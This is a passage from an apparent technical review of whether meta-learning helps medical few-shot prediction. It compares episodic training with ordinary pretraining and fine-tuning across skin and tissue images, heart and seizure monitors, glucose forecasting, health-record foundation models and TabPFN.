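With 20 examples per class, the meta-learning method moved slightly ahead of the ordinary network on skin lesions, but that result is hard to trust because the ordinary network was less accurate with 20 examples than with five. Another test better separates the effects of the method's components. It started with a network already trained on episodes, which classified 52.3% of skin lesions correctly with 20 examples per class. Plain fine-tuning raised this to 61.0%, and adding altered copies of the images raised it to 63.3%. Replacing plain fine-tuning with the version learned in episodes gave 62.7%, so the meta-learned part added nothing measurable.

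Cai and Shen argue that few real uses involve transfer between images as different as photographs and X-rays, since a more similar collection usually exists. This defence of their method is reasonable and matches their results on crops and satellite images.

Other hybrids did better on the medical collections. *SB-MTL* (2020), which combines meta-learning with transfer from a pretrained network, reached 78.4% on skin lesions and 43.0% on X-rays with 50 examples per class. The best single fine-tuned networks in Guo's study had reached 67.2% and 37.3%. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) reports that meta-learning with an added module consistently beat pretraining and fine-tuning with one or five examples per class, on the same four collections and four others. Its meta-learned networks also had 50 rounds of fine-tuning on the new examples. These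 results suggest that training in episodes can help a network that is then fine-tuned, but they don't show that episodes work well alone. The *SB-MTL* results also used 250 labelled images, 50 for each of five classes, which is far more than a rare disease is likely to supply.

### What an average over 80 studies can tell

Pachetti and Colantonio compared published scores instead of running experiments. About a third of the 80 studies in their review classified images, and 40% of those used no meta-learning. The studies without meta-learning had an average AUROC of 0.84. The average was 0.79 both for methods that learn a starting point, such as MAML, and for methods that compare images, such as prototypical networks. In studies that outlined organs or other structures, the average overlap with the correct outline was 0.79 for the comparison-based methods and 0.84 for studies without meta-learning.

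They still recommend that researchers concentrate on meta-learning, reasoning that the two groups of studies used different tests. A meta-learned model usually has to recognise classes that were absent from its training, while an ordinary model trains for the task on which it is tested and makes up for scarce labels with altered copies of images or unlabelled data. Meta-learning could therefore be the better method and still score lower because its test is harder.

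Averages like these can differ even when the methods are equally good. In the review, studies of eye images had an average AUROC of 0.96 and studies of lung images 0.69. Suppose two methods both match those averages on each organ. A method with five eye studies and four lung studies would average 0.84, and one with three eye studies and five lung studies would average 0.79, a gap due entirely to the choice of organs. The studies also varied in the number of examples they used, and only half of those on classification checked how robust their models were.

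The averages are therefore weak evidence against meta-learning. But if Pachetti and Colantonio's explanation is right, the gap should close when both kinds of model face new classes. Guo's experiment tested this with classes that were new to every network, and fine-tuning still did better. The claim that meta-learning guarantees better generalisation needs evidence from tests like this, and the review has none.

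### Tissue slides, with a closer source

Cai and Shen's defence needs to be tested with source images that resemble the target. Shakeri, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *FHIST*, using microscope images of tissue. They trained networks on 280,000 small image patches from colon samples and tested them on three other collections. One contained colon tissue from other institutions, one a mixture of colon and lung tissue, and one only breast tissue. Each task had five classes, with 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class.

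The table gives percentage accuracy for the nearest and farthest targets. Both ordinary methods keep the pretrained network frozen. One compares new images with the class averages, and the other fits a new classifier.

| | Colon, 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots | Breast, 1 shot | 5 shots | 10 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 58.1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 44.0 |
| MAML | 53.6 | 70.5 | 74.5 | 34.9 | 47.8 | 54.0 |
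| Ordinary training, class averages | 63.2 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary training, new classifier | 64.7 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 36.4 | 56.9 | 66.7 |

The comparison between prototypical networks and class averages comes closest to isolating the effect of episodes, because both methods assign an image to the class with the nearest average. They differ mainly in how the network was trained. Ordinary training scored 4 to 8 points higher than episodic training in every column. Fitting a new classifier helped little with one example per class but a great deal with ten. A source dataset closer to the target raised every method's score but did not change which approach scored highest.

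MAML did about as well as class averages on breast tissue, but with the help of statistics from the whole batch of unlabelled test images, which Reptile also used in its better scores. The best method overall, TIM, is designed to use the test images. It starts from ordinary pretraining and looks for a classifier that fits the labelled images while giving confident and varied predictions on the unlabelled ones. TIM reached 70.9% on colon tissue with one example per class, six points more than the best method that classified each image separately.

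The training episodes in this experiment may have had too little variety. The colon collection has only seven tissue types, which gives 21 ways to choose five classes, while the 64 training classes of miniImageNet give more than seven million. Meta-learning might do better on a benchmark with hundreds of tissue types, but few medical collections have nearly that many, so the limitation is realistic.

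### Two comparisons that leave the question open

*A Comparative Evaluation of Meta-Learning Models*, a 2025 study of chest X-rays by Quiñonez-Baca and colleagues, used the closest possible source for training, other diseases in the same collection. It trained on the 11 most common findings in 30,963 images that each showed a single disease, and tested on the remaining diseases, including hernia. Each task was to distinguish two diseases given ten examples of each. Prototypical networks did best among four meta-learning methods, finding 68.1% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They also needed much less computation than MAML.

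The study ranks meta-learning methods against each other but doesn't compare them with an ordinary network trained on the 11 common diseases together and then given the same few examples. Judging by the tissue results, such a network could well have matched or beaten the best meta-learning method.

The same paper lists earlier few-shot studies with far higher scores. One distinguished between Covid-19, other pneumonia and normal lungs with 95.6% accuracy from ten examples of each, and another reported up to 99.5% on X-rays. The first study pooled its images from several public repositories. Ben Ahmed and colleagues found that Covid models built on pooled images did poorly on images from other sources, so some of the difference between 68% and 95% probably reflects where the images came from. It may also be easier to tell Covid from healthy lungs than to tell one uncommon finding from another.

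*MedFMC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested few-shot methods on 22,349 images for five tasks, ranging from chest X-rays and colon tissue to photographs of newborns with jaundice. One method is called Meta-Baseline, after a method by Chen and colleagues that follows ordinary training with a round of training on episodes. The MedFMC version only compares each image with class averages in the output of a network pretrained on photographs. No method in the study was trained on episodes, so the results don't show whether episodic training helps.

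The results are more useful for choosing between simple methods. Visual prompt tuning, which learns a small set of extra inputs for a pretrained network, did better overall than class averages. With ten patients per class, its AUROC on colon tissue was 0.971, against 0.884 for class averages with a similar network. On chest X-rays the figures were 0.667 and 0.604, and on retinal images class averages were slightly ahead. Wang and colleagues could not get a fitted classifier to train properly with one or five patients per class, which is a practical reason to use class averages when there are so few cases.

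On retinal images, a network with a newly fitted classifier reached an AUROC of 0.757 with ten patients per class, compared with 0.948 with a fifth of all patients. Each shot included all the images of one patient, so shots varied in size. In the colonoscopy set, 80 patients supplied 3,865 images, about 48 each, which means a "ten-shot" task could include hundreds of images.

### Larger pretrained networks

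Pretraining on more images has helped more consistently than training in episodes. Shakeri and colleagues repeated part of their tissue experiment with a small transformer, a newer type of network. Training it on everyday photographs before training it on the colon images raised its accuracy on the nearest target from 76.8% to 83.6%, with five examples per class and a new classifier. The network could reuse features it learned from the photographs, even though they look very different from stained tissue.

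Image foundation models take this much further by pretraining on large collections of medical images. Older pathology models analysed small patches, so they missed the layout of the tissue. CAP Today's *Assessment of a multimodal whole slide foundation model for pathology* (2026) describes a newer model, TITAN, which learns from whole slides together with text such as pathologists' reports. A hospital can run its few labelled slides through such a model and fit a small classifier to the output, as with any pretrained network. None of the head-to-head tests by Guo, Shakeri and their colleagues started episodic training from a model of this kind, so a short round of episodes might still improve one, as it did for Chen and colleagues with photographs.

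Foundation models can also encode differences between scanners and laboratories along with differences between diseases, a weakness that matters more when examples are few. Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, found that choosing more robust models, aligning images with text and correcting the output afterwards all reduced the risk of the resulting errors but did not remove it. The pneumonia networks relied on a similar shortcut, and a classifier whose five labelled cases all came from one laboratory could hardly avoid doing the same.

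### Flagging a rare disease without any examples

Another approach is to train a model without any examples of the rare disease. In *AI-based Anomaly Detection for Clinical-Grade Histopathological Diagnostics*, published in *NEJM AI* (Bernstein Network, 2024), Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained models only on common findings in stomach and colon biopsies and had them flag anything that looked different. The method suits these biopsies because ten findings make up about 90% of cases, and the other 10% are spread over 56 diseases, many of them cancers.

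Their best method uses tissue from other organs as a stand-in for unknown diseases. For the stomach model, they labelled patches from stomach slides with common findings as normal and patches from other organs, such as the kidney, liver and prostate, as abnormal, then trained a network to tell them apart. Other organs differ enough from the stomach to teach the network what counts as normal, but they are similar enough that it has to learn fine details of the tissue. The network scores every patch of a new slide, and the slide's score is the average of the highest-scoring tenth. They trained a colon model in the same way.

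The models were tested on slides from the Charité hospital in Berlin, 200 of which showed uncommon diseases. The AUROC was 0.950 for the stomach and 0.910 for the colon. Without retraining, the AUROC on slides from a Munich hospital with a different scanner was 0.945 for the stomach and 0.859 for the colon. Cancers were the easiest to detect, and about 100 slides of common findings were enough to define normal tissue.

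A simpler alternative came close without any training on stand-ins. It used a general pathology network pretrained on 32,220 slides, most of them of cancers, and scored each patch by its distance from the most similar normal patches. The best version reached 0.950 for the stomach and 0.898 for the colon.

The models had particular trouble with two colon conditions. One is a harmless brown discolouration, and the other is a bacterial infection that appears only as a thin fuzzy line on the surface, which pathologists usually need special stains to see. These misses make it hard to accept the paper's claim that the method can be expected to detect any abnormality by design.

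To estimate how much work the system could save, Dippel and colleagues chose a threshold low enough to flag every uncommon case in the Berlin data. With that threshold, the system could clear 36.2% of stomach slides but only 4.2% of colon slides. If they accepted missing 5% of the uncommon cases, the shares rose to 72.9% and 38.2%. They conclude that a system could automatically handle up to a third of biopsies with common findings without risk of missing a rare disease. This conclusion is too strong because they set the threshold using the same cases it had to catch, and a new hospital would have cases that score lower.

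Anomaly detection cannot replace a few-shot classifier, since it only flags a slide as unusual and leaves the diagnosis to a pathologist. It also needs rare cases for testing, though not for training. The 200 uncommon slides averaged fewer than four per disease, and the team had to search archives going back to 2000 to find 74 of them.

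## Can meta-learning adapt a monitor to a single patient?

A heart or brain monitor usually has to detect a well-known condition in a patient it has no data on. Researchers have plenty of recordings of abnormal heartbeats, but a new patient's signal differs from all of them because of anatomy and the position of the electrodes. Meta-learning suits this problem if each patient is treated as a task, with a few minutes of the patient's signal as the support set and the rest as the query set. Recordings of several hundred people then provide several hundred tasks, more than most hospitals could get by treating each disease as a task.

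However, "abnormal" means the same thing for every patient, so a network may memorise that meaning instead of using the support set. As with a new hospital, the baselines should include an ordinary network fine-tuned on the same few minutes of data.

*A Survey of Few-Shot Learning for Biomedical Time Series* (Li, Denison and Zhu, 2024) reviews 55 studies. Some create synthetic signals, some compare new signals with stored examples, some use specially designed networks, and others look for a good starting point for training, as MAML does. Adapting a model to a new recording from a known patient is easier than adapting it to a new patient, and adapting it to a new disease or device may be harder still.

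### A heart monitor, from calibration to use

Silva, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Prototype Head Adaptation for On-Device ECG Personalization on PSoC 6*, built a monitor that adapts on a small, cheap chip. They used a public collection of half-hour ECGs to train a tiny network, with 1,314 weights, to tell normal heartbeats from abnormal ones. They did this training on a computer, then froze the network and copied it to the chip.

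To calibrate the monitor, someone labels up to ten normal and ten abnormal beats from the new patient. In the experiment the labels came with the public recordings, but in use a clinician would have to supply them. The network on the chip turns each labelled beat into 32 numbers, and the chip averages these for each class. The two averages are the only values that calibration changes. The chip then assigns each later beat to the class with the nearer average, as a prototypical network does. Calibrating on ten beats of each kind takes about a quarter of a second, and classifying a beat takes 11 milliseconds.

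Silva and colleagues tested the system on patients who were not in the training data. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal beats. With ten beats of each kind, the score rose from 0.646 for the general model to 0.797. With one of each, it rose from 0.635 to 0.731, while refitting the network's last layer on the same two beats gave 0.671. This advantage over refitting depended on the network's size, and in two larger networks refitting did better with one beat of each kind.

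This is a clear gain from a patient's own data, but Silva and colleagues trained the network in the ordinary way, without meta-learning.

Abnormal beats are the hardest part of the calibration to get. The researchers excluded patients with too few of them for both calibration and testing, but a new wearer may well have none. They therefore also tried updating only the average for normal beats and keeping the general average for abnormal ones. This raised the score from 0.649 to 0.699, about a third of the gain from updating both averages. A device would collect the normal beats automatically by assuming that the beats it records are normal, which could be wrong for a patient whose rhythm is already disturbed.

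*Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway* (2026) goes further by using no labels from the patient. It uses the first five minutes of signal to adjust the averages for normal beats and for early beats that start in the upper part of the heart. Both kinds usually spread through the lower chambers by the same route, so a patient whose normal beats have an unusual shape is likely to have such early beats with a similarly unusual shape. The method doesn't change the averages for beats that start in the lower chambers. On 493 people wearing a chest patch, it did significantly better than the unadapted model and a version that adjusted only the normal average. Both this method and Silva's relied on something else to locate each heartbeat, so the tests don't include errors from that step.

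### MetaWearS adapts to a device more than to a person

MetaWearS, which Amirshahi, Toosi and colleagues (2026) designed for wearables, trains on episodes. *A meta-learning method with reduced data requirements* reports tests on epileptic seizures, using brain recordings (EEG), and on atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, using ECGs.

For seizures, training used 1,476 hours of hospital EEG from 675 people, and fine-tuning used data from a few patients in a 14-person collection recorded at another hospital. For atrial fibrillation, training used 7,561 short public ECGs, and fine-tuning used up to 25 minutes of signal from a wearable device in a Tehran hospital. The Tehran collection had 303 recordings of 40 seconds each, about half of which were kept for testing.

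The support and query patients in each episode are different, so the system learns to apply examples from some patients to others, and its averages describe a group of wearers. This helps to introduce a new device, but it is not patient-as-task learning.

The AUROC for seizures was 0.703 after fine-tuning on one patient and 0.877 after fine-tuning on five. For atrial fibrillation, it reached 0.93 with 25 minutes of signal. With five minutes, it was 0.82 in the paper's summary and 0.89 in its comparison with other training.

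Amirshahi and colleagues compared MetaWearS with a network trained on the large collection and used unchanged. The median gain in AUROC was 0.027 for seizures and 0.290 for atrial fibrillation, where the device was new to the network. A network trained only on the wearable's data stayed below 0.80 even with 90 minutes of signal. MetaWearS also beat MAML by 0.064 on atrial fibrillation, but the two did about equally well on seizures.

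No baseline fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained network on the same few minutes of data, so the large gain on atrial fibrillation could come entirely from seeing some data from the new device. In a separate test, removing the fine-tuning lowered the AUROC by about 0.10 for atrial fibrillation and 0.125 for seizures, so the local data clearly mattered.

Once the device is in use, clinicians label new stretches of signal, a server recalculates the class averages, and the device receives them by Bluetooth. For a model fine-tuned on one epilepsy patient, updating the averages with 16 minutes of labelled signal from two more people raised the AUROC from 0.703 to 0.756. Using only one example of each class lowered the AUROC slightly, probably because a single example may be untypical. Fine-tuning the whole network on three patients gave 0.868, though probably with more labelled signal, so updating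 only the averages may be much less accurate.

Sending only the averages used 456 times less energy than sending the whole seizure model, and 418 times less for atrial fibrillation. This saving matters only if updates are frequent, because sending the full seizure model takes about a quarter of a second. Monitoring takes 1.9 seconds of computing for each 12-second window, or nearly four hours a day, so one full update a day would hardly affect the battery.

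### Seizures need more than a few minutes

The seizure results with a patient's own data are less encouraging. *Multimodal Pretraining for Generalizable EEG Representation Learning* (2026) tested a large pretrained EEG model on children with epilepsy. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of seizure and non-seizure segments classified correctly, so guessing gives 0.5. In five of the children, the model scored about 0.47 with no data from the child and 0.49 to 0.51 after fine-tuning on 5–40% of the child's recordings. It reached 0.643 only with 60%, which is too much labelled data to count as few-shot learning.

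One reason is that a calibration recording may contain no seizures. If a person has one a month on average, at random times, a day of recording has about a 3% chance of including one, and a week about a 21% chance. *Addressing data limitations in seizure prediction through transfer learning* (Lopes, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) used other patients' recordings because each patient had so few seizures. Seizures recorded earlier in hospital could help, but the electrodes may differ from those on the wearable.

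One seizure is sometimes enough to adapt a monitor to a patient. *A Composable Channel-Adaptive Architecture for Seizure Classification* (2025) used recordings from electrodes inside the skull. In a collection of long recordings, fine-tuning on a single seizure from the patient worked best, and using too many made the results worse. In a collection of short recordings, one seizure was not enough.

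### Glucose sensors label their own data

Blood glucose forecasting is much easier to personalise. A half-hour forecast can later be checked against the sensor's own reading, so each day of wear adds labelled examples without any work by a clinician.

*PMB-NN* (2026) fits a model of the body's glucose control to each person with type 1 diabetes. The table gives its median error in one set of tests, in milligrams per decilitre.

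| Personal data | 30 minutes ahead | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 27.2 | 34.4 | 42.4 |
| 15 days | 18.3 | 25.8 | 33.1 |
| Full protocol | 16.2 | 25.0 | 30.2 |

An error of 27 is large when doctors treat anything below 70 as low, because a true reading of 65 could be forecast as 92. Two weeks of wear removed most of the excess error, and that is a short wait for a sensor people wear all the time.

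Data from other people can shorten the time needed to adapt a monitor to one patient. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients*, a study of 84 children and adolescents, found that the best approach was to pretrain on 380 adults, fine-tune on the children as a group, and then fine-tune on each child. In *Personalized Blood Glucose Forecasting from Limited CGM Data Using Incrementally Retrained LSTM*, Shen and Kleinberg (2025) adapted a network to each person gradually as data arrived, which lowered the error by 30% in one group and 22% in another compared with a standard network. Researchers have also applied MAML to glucose forecasting, but both of these studies got good results with forms of pretraining and fine-tuning, which are simpler.

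### After the calibration

A monitor calibrated to a patient may fit less well within days, because electrodes move and the signal changes with sleep, exercise and treatment. Most of the heart studies cannot show how much this matters. Silva and colleagues took calibration and test beats from the same half-hour recordings. *A lightweight deep neural network for personalized detecting ventricular arrhythmias* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used calibration and test signals that did not overlap, but the gap between them could be as short as two seconds.

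*Personalization on a Budget* (2025) updates a seizure detection model about six times a day to deal with drift. The method picks out the stretches of signal worth labelling, an average of 6.5 minutes a day, and retrains on an hour of stored older signal so that the model keeps what it learned. Its F1 score was 21% higher than that of a model with no data from the patient. Someone has to label those minutes every day, which may be practical in a hospital but is much harder at home.

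A few corrections made during use can improve a monitor considerably. The survey by Li and colleagues describes a seizure-detection chip trained on one example from a patient. It detected 39.5% of the seizure segments in four hours of recording. After the researchers added three missed segments and one false alarm to its training examples, it detected 71.9%. This result comes from one patient, and the correction relied on somebody noticing the missed seizures.

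A monitor also has to work on new devices, whose signals may be noisier. When Amirshahi and colleagues added moderate artificial noise to the test signals, the AUROC fell by about 0.03 for seizures and by about 0.17, to roughly 0.76, for atrial fibrillation. Movement and loose electrodes would cause less regular errors than this artificial noise. Sun and colleagues tested their system on 30 patients who recorded their own ECGs by gripping a handheld device. It reached an AUROC of 0.965 after calibration on the same device, but they gave no score for an ordinary network on these patients.

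### Own data or meta-learning?

Most of the gain seems to come from having some of the patient's own data, and meta-learning appears to add a smaller amount that varies between studies. The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, whose system, MetaVA, detects dangerous rhythms that start in the heart's lower chambers and treats each patient as a MAML task. They trained it on two public collections with fewer than a hundred recordings in total and tested it on patients from a third. Each new patient supplied ten two-second windows with the dangerous rhythm and ten without, plus the same number of each for choosing settings.

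The table shows the parts of the system separately. The "curriculum" starts training on easier patients, and the "extra step" comes just before fine-tuning. Every row uses the patient's own data.

| Training on other patients | Adapting to the new patient | AUROC | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Fine-tuning | 0.957 | 0.883 | 93.9% |
| MAML | Fine-tuning | 0.968 | 0.893 | 91.1% |
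| MAML and curriculum | Fine-tuning | 0.973 | 0.923 | 93.5% |
| MAML | Extra step and fine-tuning | 0.971 | 0.896 | 91.4% |
| MAML and curriculum | Extra step and fine-tuning | 0.984 | 0.940 | 96.0% |

Replacing ordinary training with MAML raised the AUROC by 0.011 and lowered the accuracy. The full system did better on every measure, but part of its lead comes from the extra step, which the paper's equations define as two rounds of ordinary gradient descent on the patient's data, with different step sizes. That step could equally follow ordinary pretraining, but Sun and colleagues did not test this combination. The third collection has only 16 patients, and the 95% confidence interval for the full system's AUROC runs from 0.971 to 0.992, about twice as wide as the gap between MAML and ordinary training.

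The calibration also required ten windows of a potentially fatal rhythm, so a person who has never had that rhythm could not calibrate the system. With five windows of each kind on the handheld device, the average AUROC fell to 0.914.

The survey's strongest evidence for treating each patient as a task is a blood pressure study that compared MAML with ordinary pretraining, using the same network and training patients for both. The two methods did equally well on new patients before fine-tuning, but MAML was significantly better after fine-tuning on ten examples from each patient, as it is designed to be. In a study of EEG signals from people imagining movements, Reptile did no better than ordinary pretraining. The researchers suggested that EEG collections are too small and too variable for a network to learn features that carry over between people.

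Li and colleagues warn that such results are hard to compare because many studies use private data and most compare their method with networks not designed for small samples. The few-shot tasks are usually sampled artificially from larger recordings, so scores can change considerably with the choice of calibration examples. They recommend repeating the sampling many times and reporting the average.

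## Do large pretrained models of records, tables and text make meta-learning unnecessary?

On images and monitoring signals, ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning has mostly matched or beaten training on episodes. Researchers have since pretrained models on millions of patient records, millions of artificial tables or much of the medical literature. These models do well when labels are scarce, and they are the obvious first choice for many hospital predictions. But TabPFN, the model trained on artificial tables, was itself built by meta-learning. Also, once a task has a few hundred labels, simple models that use counts of medical codes often catch up with the large ones.

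### Learning from the next event

A record model learns from the order of events in patients' files, with the next entry serving as the label. Suppose a woman's record shows fatigue, then a high TSH result, then a diagnosis of an underactive thyroid. The model uses this history to give a probability to every code that might come next. If the next entry is a prescription for thyroid hormone and the model gave it 20%, the log loss is −ln(0.2), or about 1.6. At 80%, the loss would be about 0.2.

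The Stanford model that Wornow and colleagues released has 141 million weights and turns each patient's history into 768 numbers. For each task, they fitted a small classifier, a logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability. The main baseline was boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The trees used counts of the codes in each record and learned only from the same few patients.

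The fifteen tasks fall into four groups: laboratory results, new diagnoses, chest X-ray findings and hospital operations such as readmission. Wornow and colleagues varied the training set from one example per class to 128. With one example, neither method learned much. The pretrained model's average AUROC was higher than the trees' in all four groups up to 64 examples per class. Above 64, the trees did better on new diagnoses, the group that includes lupus, celiac disease and pancreatic cancer.

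Wornow and colleagues suggest two reasons for the reversal. The network learned to predict the next code, which prepares it poorly to predict a diagnosis up to a year away. A few codes may also track a disease closely, and with enough examples a tree can find them directly, while the logistic regression uses 768 general-purpose numbers.

None of the tests on these Stanford records included a network trained on episodes, so they show that pretraining is better than starting from scratch, but not whether it is better than meta-learning. The nearest evidence is Zhu's intensive care experiment, in which MetaPred was worse at predicting death and readmission than a network trained on all patients.

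### Language models as readers of records

A general language model can do the same job without training on patient records. Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, replaced each code with its name, listed the most recent occurrence of each one and gave the text to a language model with about 8 billion weights. The model turned the text into a list of numbers, and a logistic regression made predictions from those numbers. The table shows average AUROCs when every method had all the training labels.

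| | Stanford, all tasks | Stanford, new diagnoses | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford record model | 0.769 | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Language model | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.751 |
| Boosted trees on code counts | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.708 |

The trees did slightly better at Stanford, partly because Hegselmann and colleagues had improved them by adding test values and the timing of events. With eight examples per class, the language model was significantly better than the trees on eight of the fifteen tasks and worse on none. With 64 examples, it was better on one and worse on two. The trees probably did poorly in UK Biobank because the outcomes were rare there.

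Combining the numbers from the language model and the record model raised the Stanford average to 0.788, so each model's numbers seem to contain information the other's lack.

Leaving the large language model unchanged also worked better than fine-tuning it, with scores of 0.733 and 0.717 at 128 examples per class. A related model asked for a plain yes or no scored 0.611 with no examples and 0.636 with two worked examples in the prompt, and adding more examples did not help. On skin lesion images, by contrast, fine-tuning all the weights had beaten training a new classifier on frozen features.

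Chen, Pekis and Brown (2025), in *Building the EHR Foundation Model via Next Event Prediction*, combined the two approaches by training a language model to predict the next event in the records of 1.2 million patients, mostly with cancer. Their table does not support their claim of a state-of-the-art result on celiac disease. The model's AUROC was 0.59, against 0.758 for logistic regression on code counts, though the test set has very few celiac patients. Across the six new diagnoses, the model beat the best of three count-based methods only on hypertension, although picking the best of three afterwards favors the older methods.

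### Moving a record model to another hospital

A record model can use only the codes in its training data. The Stanford model covers 26,249 codes, and Hegselmann and colleagues could match only 16% of UK Biobank's 50,702 codes to them. The language model could process the names of all the codes. Limiting it to the codes that the Stanford model covered cut its AUROC from 0.751 to 0.743, so the missing codes account for about half of its lead over the Stanford model on UK Biobank.

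Sun, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management*, dealt with the problem by first translating the codes into one shared set. They trained EHR-FM on more than 5 million patients in Taiwan and the United States. A drug such as paracetamol may have one code in the American data and hundreds of billing codes in Taiwan, so they matched codes with official conversion tables and used a language model for those the tables didn't cover. They then tested EHR-FM on the six Stanford diagnoses. Although it had never trained on Stanford patients, it beat the Stanford model at nearly every number of examples.

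Pang, Park and colleagues (2025) report something similar in *CEHR-XGPT* for a model trained on 2.6 million patients at Columbia University's hospital in New York. The model had the best overall results of any published model on the Stanford diagnoses. Before fine-tuning it, they had to add more than 5,000 codes that Columbia did not use.

Fine-tuning was also unreliable for the rarest outcomes. It raised CEHR-XGPT's average AUROC on new diagnoses by 1.9%, but on pancreatic cancer the fine-tuned model did worse than a simple classifier fitted to the unchanged model. In a plainer version of the network, fine-tuning hurt performance on both pancreatic cancer and celiac disease. Pang and colleagues conclude that the simple classifier may be safer when cases are very scarce, which agrees with Hegselmann's result.

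Both studies are encouraging for small hospitals, which could use an existing model instead of building one. But both use data from the same 6,739 Stanford patients, and for two of the six diagnoses the test set includes fewer than 20 affected people, too few to rank the models reliably.

### Prediction with no labels at all

A model that predicts the next event can also simulate a patient's future by predicting an event, adding it to the record and predicting again. Pang and colleagues generated 50 such futures per patient and used the share that contained an outcome as the estimated risk of that outcome. This method predicted 30-day readmission in heart failure patients with an AUROC of 0.668, without using labelled examples. Logistic regression on code counts, trained on a large labelled group, scored 0.641, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.701.

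Simulation works badly for rare outcomes. If a patient's true risk is 1% and the model generates 20 futures, there is an 82% chance that none contains the outcome, which gives an estimated risk of zero. Otherwise the estimate is at least 5%. This makes it hard to tell patients at low risk from those at moderate risk.

In *EveryQuery*, Chandak, Kondas and colleagues (2026) avoid simulation by training a model to answer questions about whether a certain code will occur in a certain period, such as death between now and discharge. A question can also include conditions, so that one about readmission applies only to patients who leave hospital alive. For training, they built 5 million examples by picking a patient, a date and periods at random, and took the answers from the later part of the record. As in meta-learning, the model trains on a vast number of tasks, but the question defines the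 new task, so the model needs no support set.

EveryQuery was trained separately on each of three datasets and compared with a simulation model that generated 20 futures. EveryQuery had the higher AUROC on all 38 tasks in the Boston intensive care data and on 94% of 100 tasks at a large academic hospital, with average gains of 14.3% and 12.7%. On the third and smallest dataset, the difference was not significant. Its lead was generally largest for rare outcomes, and each answer took about 580 times less computing. EveryQuery did worse at predicting common events that depend on habit as well as health. For an outpatient visit within a year, its AUROC was 0.543, barely above chance, compared with 0.720 for simulation.

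"Rare" in this study means something like a 1% chance of dying within a year, which is 20 times as common as a disease that affects 1 in 2,000 people. This kind of model also cannot distinguish a disease that has no code of its own, and most rare diseases lack their own ICD-10 code.

### TabPFN learns from invented tables

Many clinical studies have no long timelines, only a table with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. Noah Hollmann and colleagues designed TabPFN for this case. It learns as follows:

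1. A program invents a random rule that connects some columns to each other and to a label, and uses the rule to generate a table of imaginary cases.
2. The program hides the labels of some rows.
3. A transformer reads the whole table, including the labels that are still visible, and gives a probability for each hidden one.
4. The program compares these probabilities with the hidden labels and adjusts the transformer's weights.

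It repeats this process millions of times, generating a new rule each time. To use the trained model, researchers give it a single table containing their labelled patients and the new patient. The model returns a prediction in a single pass, without changing its weights.

TabPFN's pretraining amounts to episodic training. Each synthetic table is a task, with the labeled rows as the support set and the remaining rows as the query set. TabPFN belongs to the group of meta-learning methods that Rafiei and colleagues call model-based.

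Training minimises the average of −ln q(y | x, D), where D is the labelled rows, x is a new row, y is its label and q is the probability that the network gives. The average is lowest when q is the probability that Bayes' rule would give using the exact process by which the program generates its tables. That process therefore acts as a prior.

A table whose only column is the label shows this. In the registry of twelve patients with inflamed blood vessels, five lost kidney function. If the program had chosen the rate in each invented table evenly between 0% and 100%, the best prediction of a thirteenth patient's risk would be (5 + 1) ÷ (12 + 2), or 43%. If it had favoured low rates, with the same effect as adding ten patients to the registry, one of them a case, the prediction would be (5 + 1) ÷ (12 + 10), or 27%. With 1,200 patients and 500 cases, the two predictions would be 42% and 41%.

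Meta-learning on real diseases can run short of source tasks, and the network may memorise what makes a "case". Invented tables solve both problems, because they can be generated in large numbers and the rule for a case is different in every table. But they contain no medical knowledge. TabPFN treats creatinine as a column of numbers, with no link to kidney function, whereas ProMeta had learned from 783 real diseases which proteins tend to matter.

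Hollmann's team reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that TabPFN beat the best earlier methods by a wide margin on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In under three seconds, it outperformed a combination of the strongest competitors tuned for four hours. Those tests used general tables, and results on clinical data have been less favourable.

### TabPFN on clinical data

*Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) tested TabPFN and its relatives against older methods on twelve small and medium-sized health datasets and two large intensive care collections. The TabPFN family ranked well on the smaller datasets without tuning. Boosted trees and networks that select their own variables ranked higher on the large collections than they had on the smaller datasets.

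The researchers then varied one property of the intensive care data at a time. With about 1,000 patients, the TabPFN family was the most accurate. Beyond about 10,000, ordinary neural networks trained on the task matched or passed several of its members. Adding variables also made some of the family perform worse, especially TabDPT, while the best older methods performed about as well with 500 variables as with 200.

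Rare outcomes reduced performance the most. The researchers kept 10,000 training patients and cut the number of cases to about 20, or one for every 500 non-cases, and every method got worse. The performance of the best older method fell sharply below about 200 cases, and that of two members of the TabPFN family fell sharply below about 50.

Those two look up the past patients most similar to the new one and read only those, not the whole table. When the outcome is rare, the selection may include no cases. If one patient in 200 is a case and the similarity measure is uninformative, a selection of 100 patients has a 61% chance of containing none. To address this, the researchers trained the similarity measure on the outcome itself, with extra weight on cases, which improved the AUPRC by about 12% at the most extreme imbalance.

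They also tested the remedy on a private hospital dataset, predicting infection with a dangerous group of antibiotic-resistant bacteria. TabPFN had an AUPRC of 0.022, and XGBoost, a popular form of boosted trees, had 0.036. The better of the two repaired versions reached 0.232, a large improvement, though the remedy's designers ran the test themselves.

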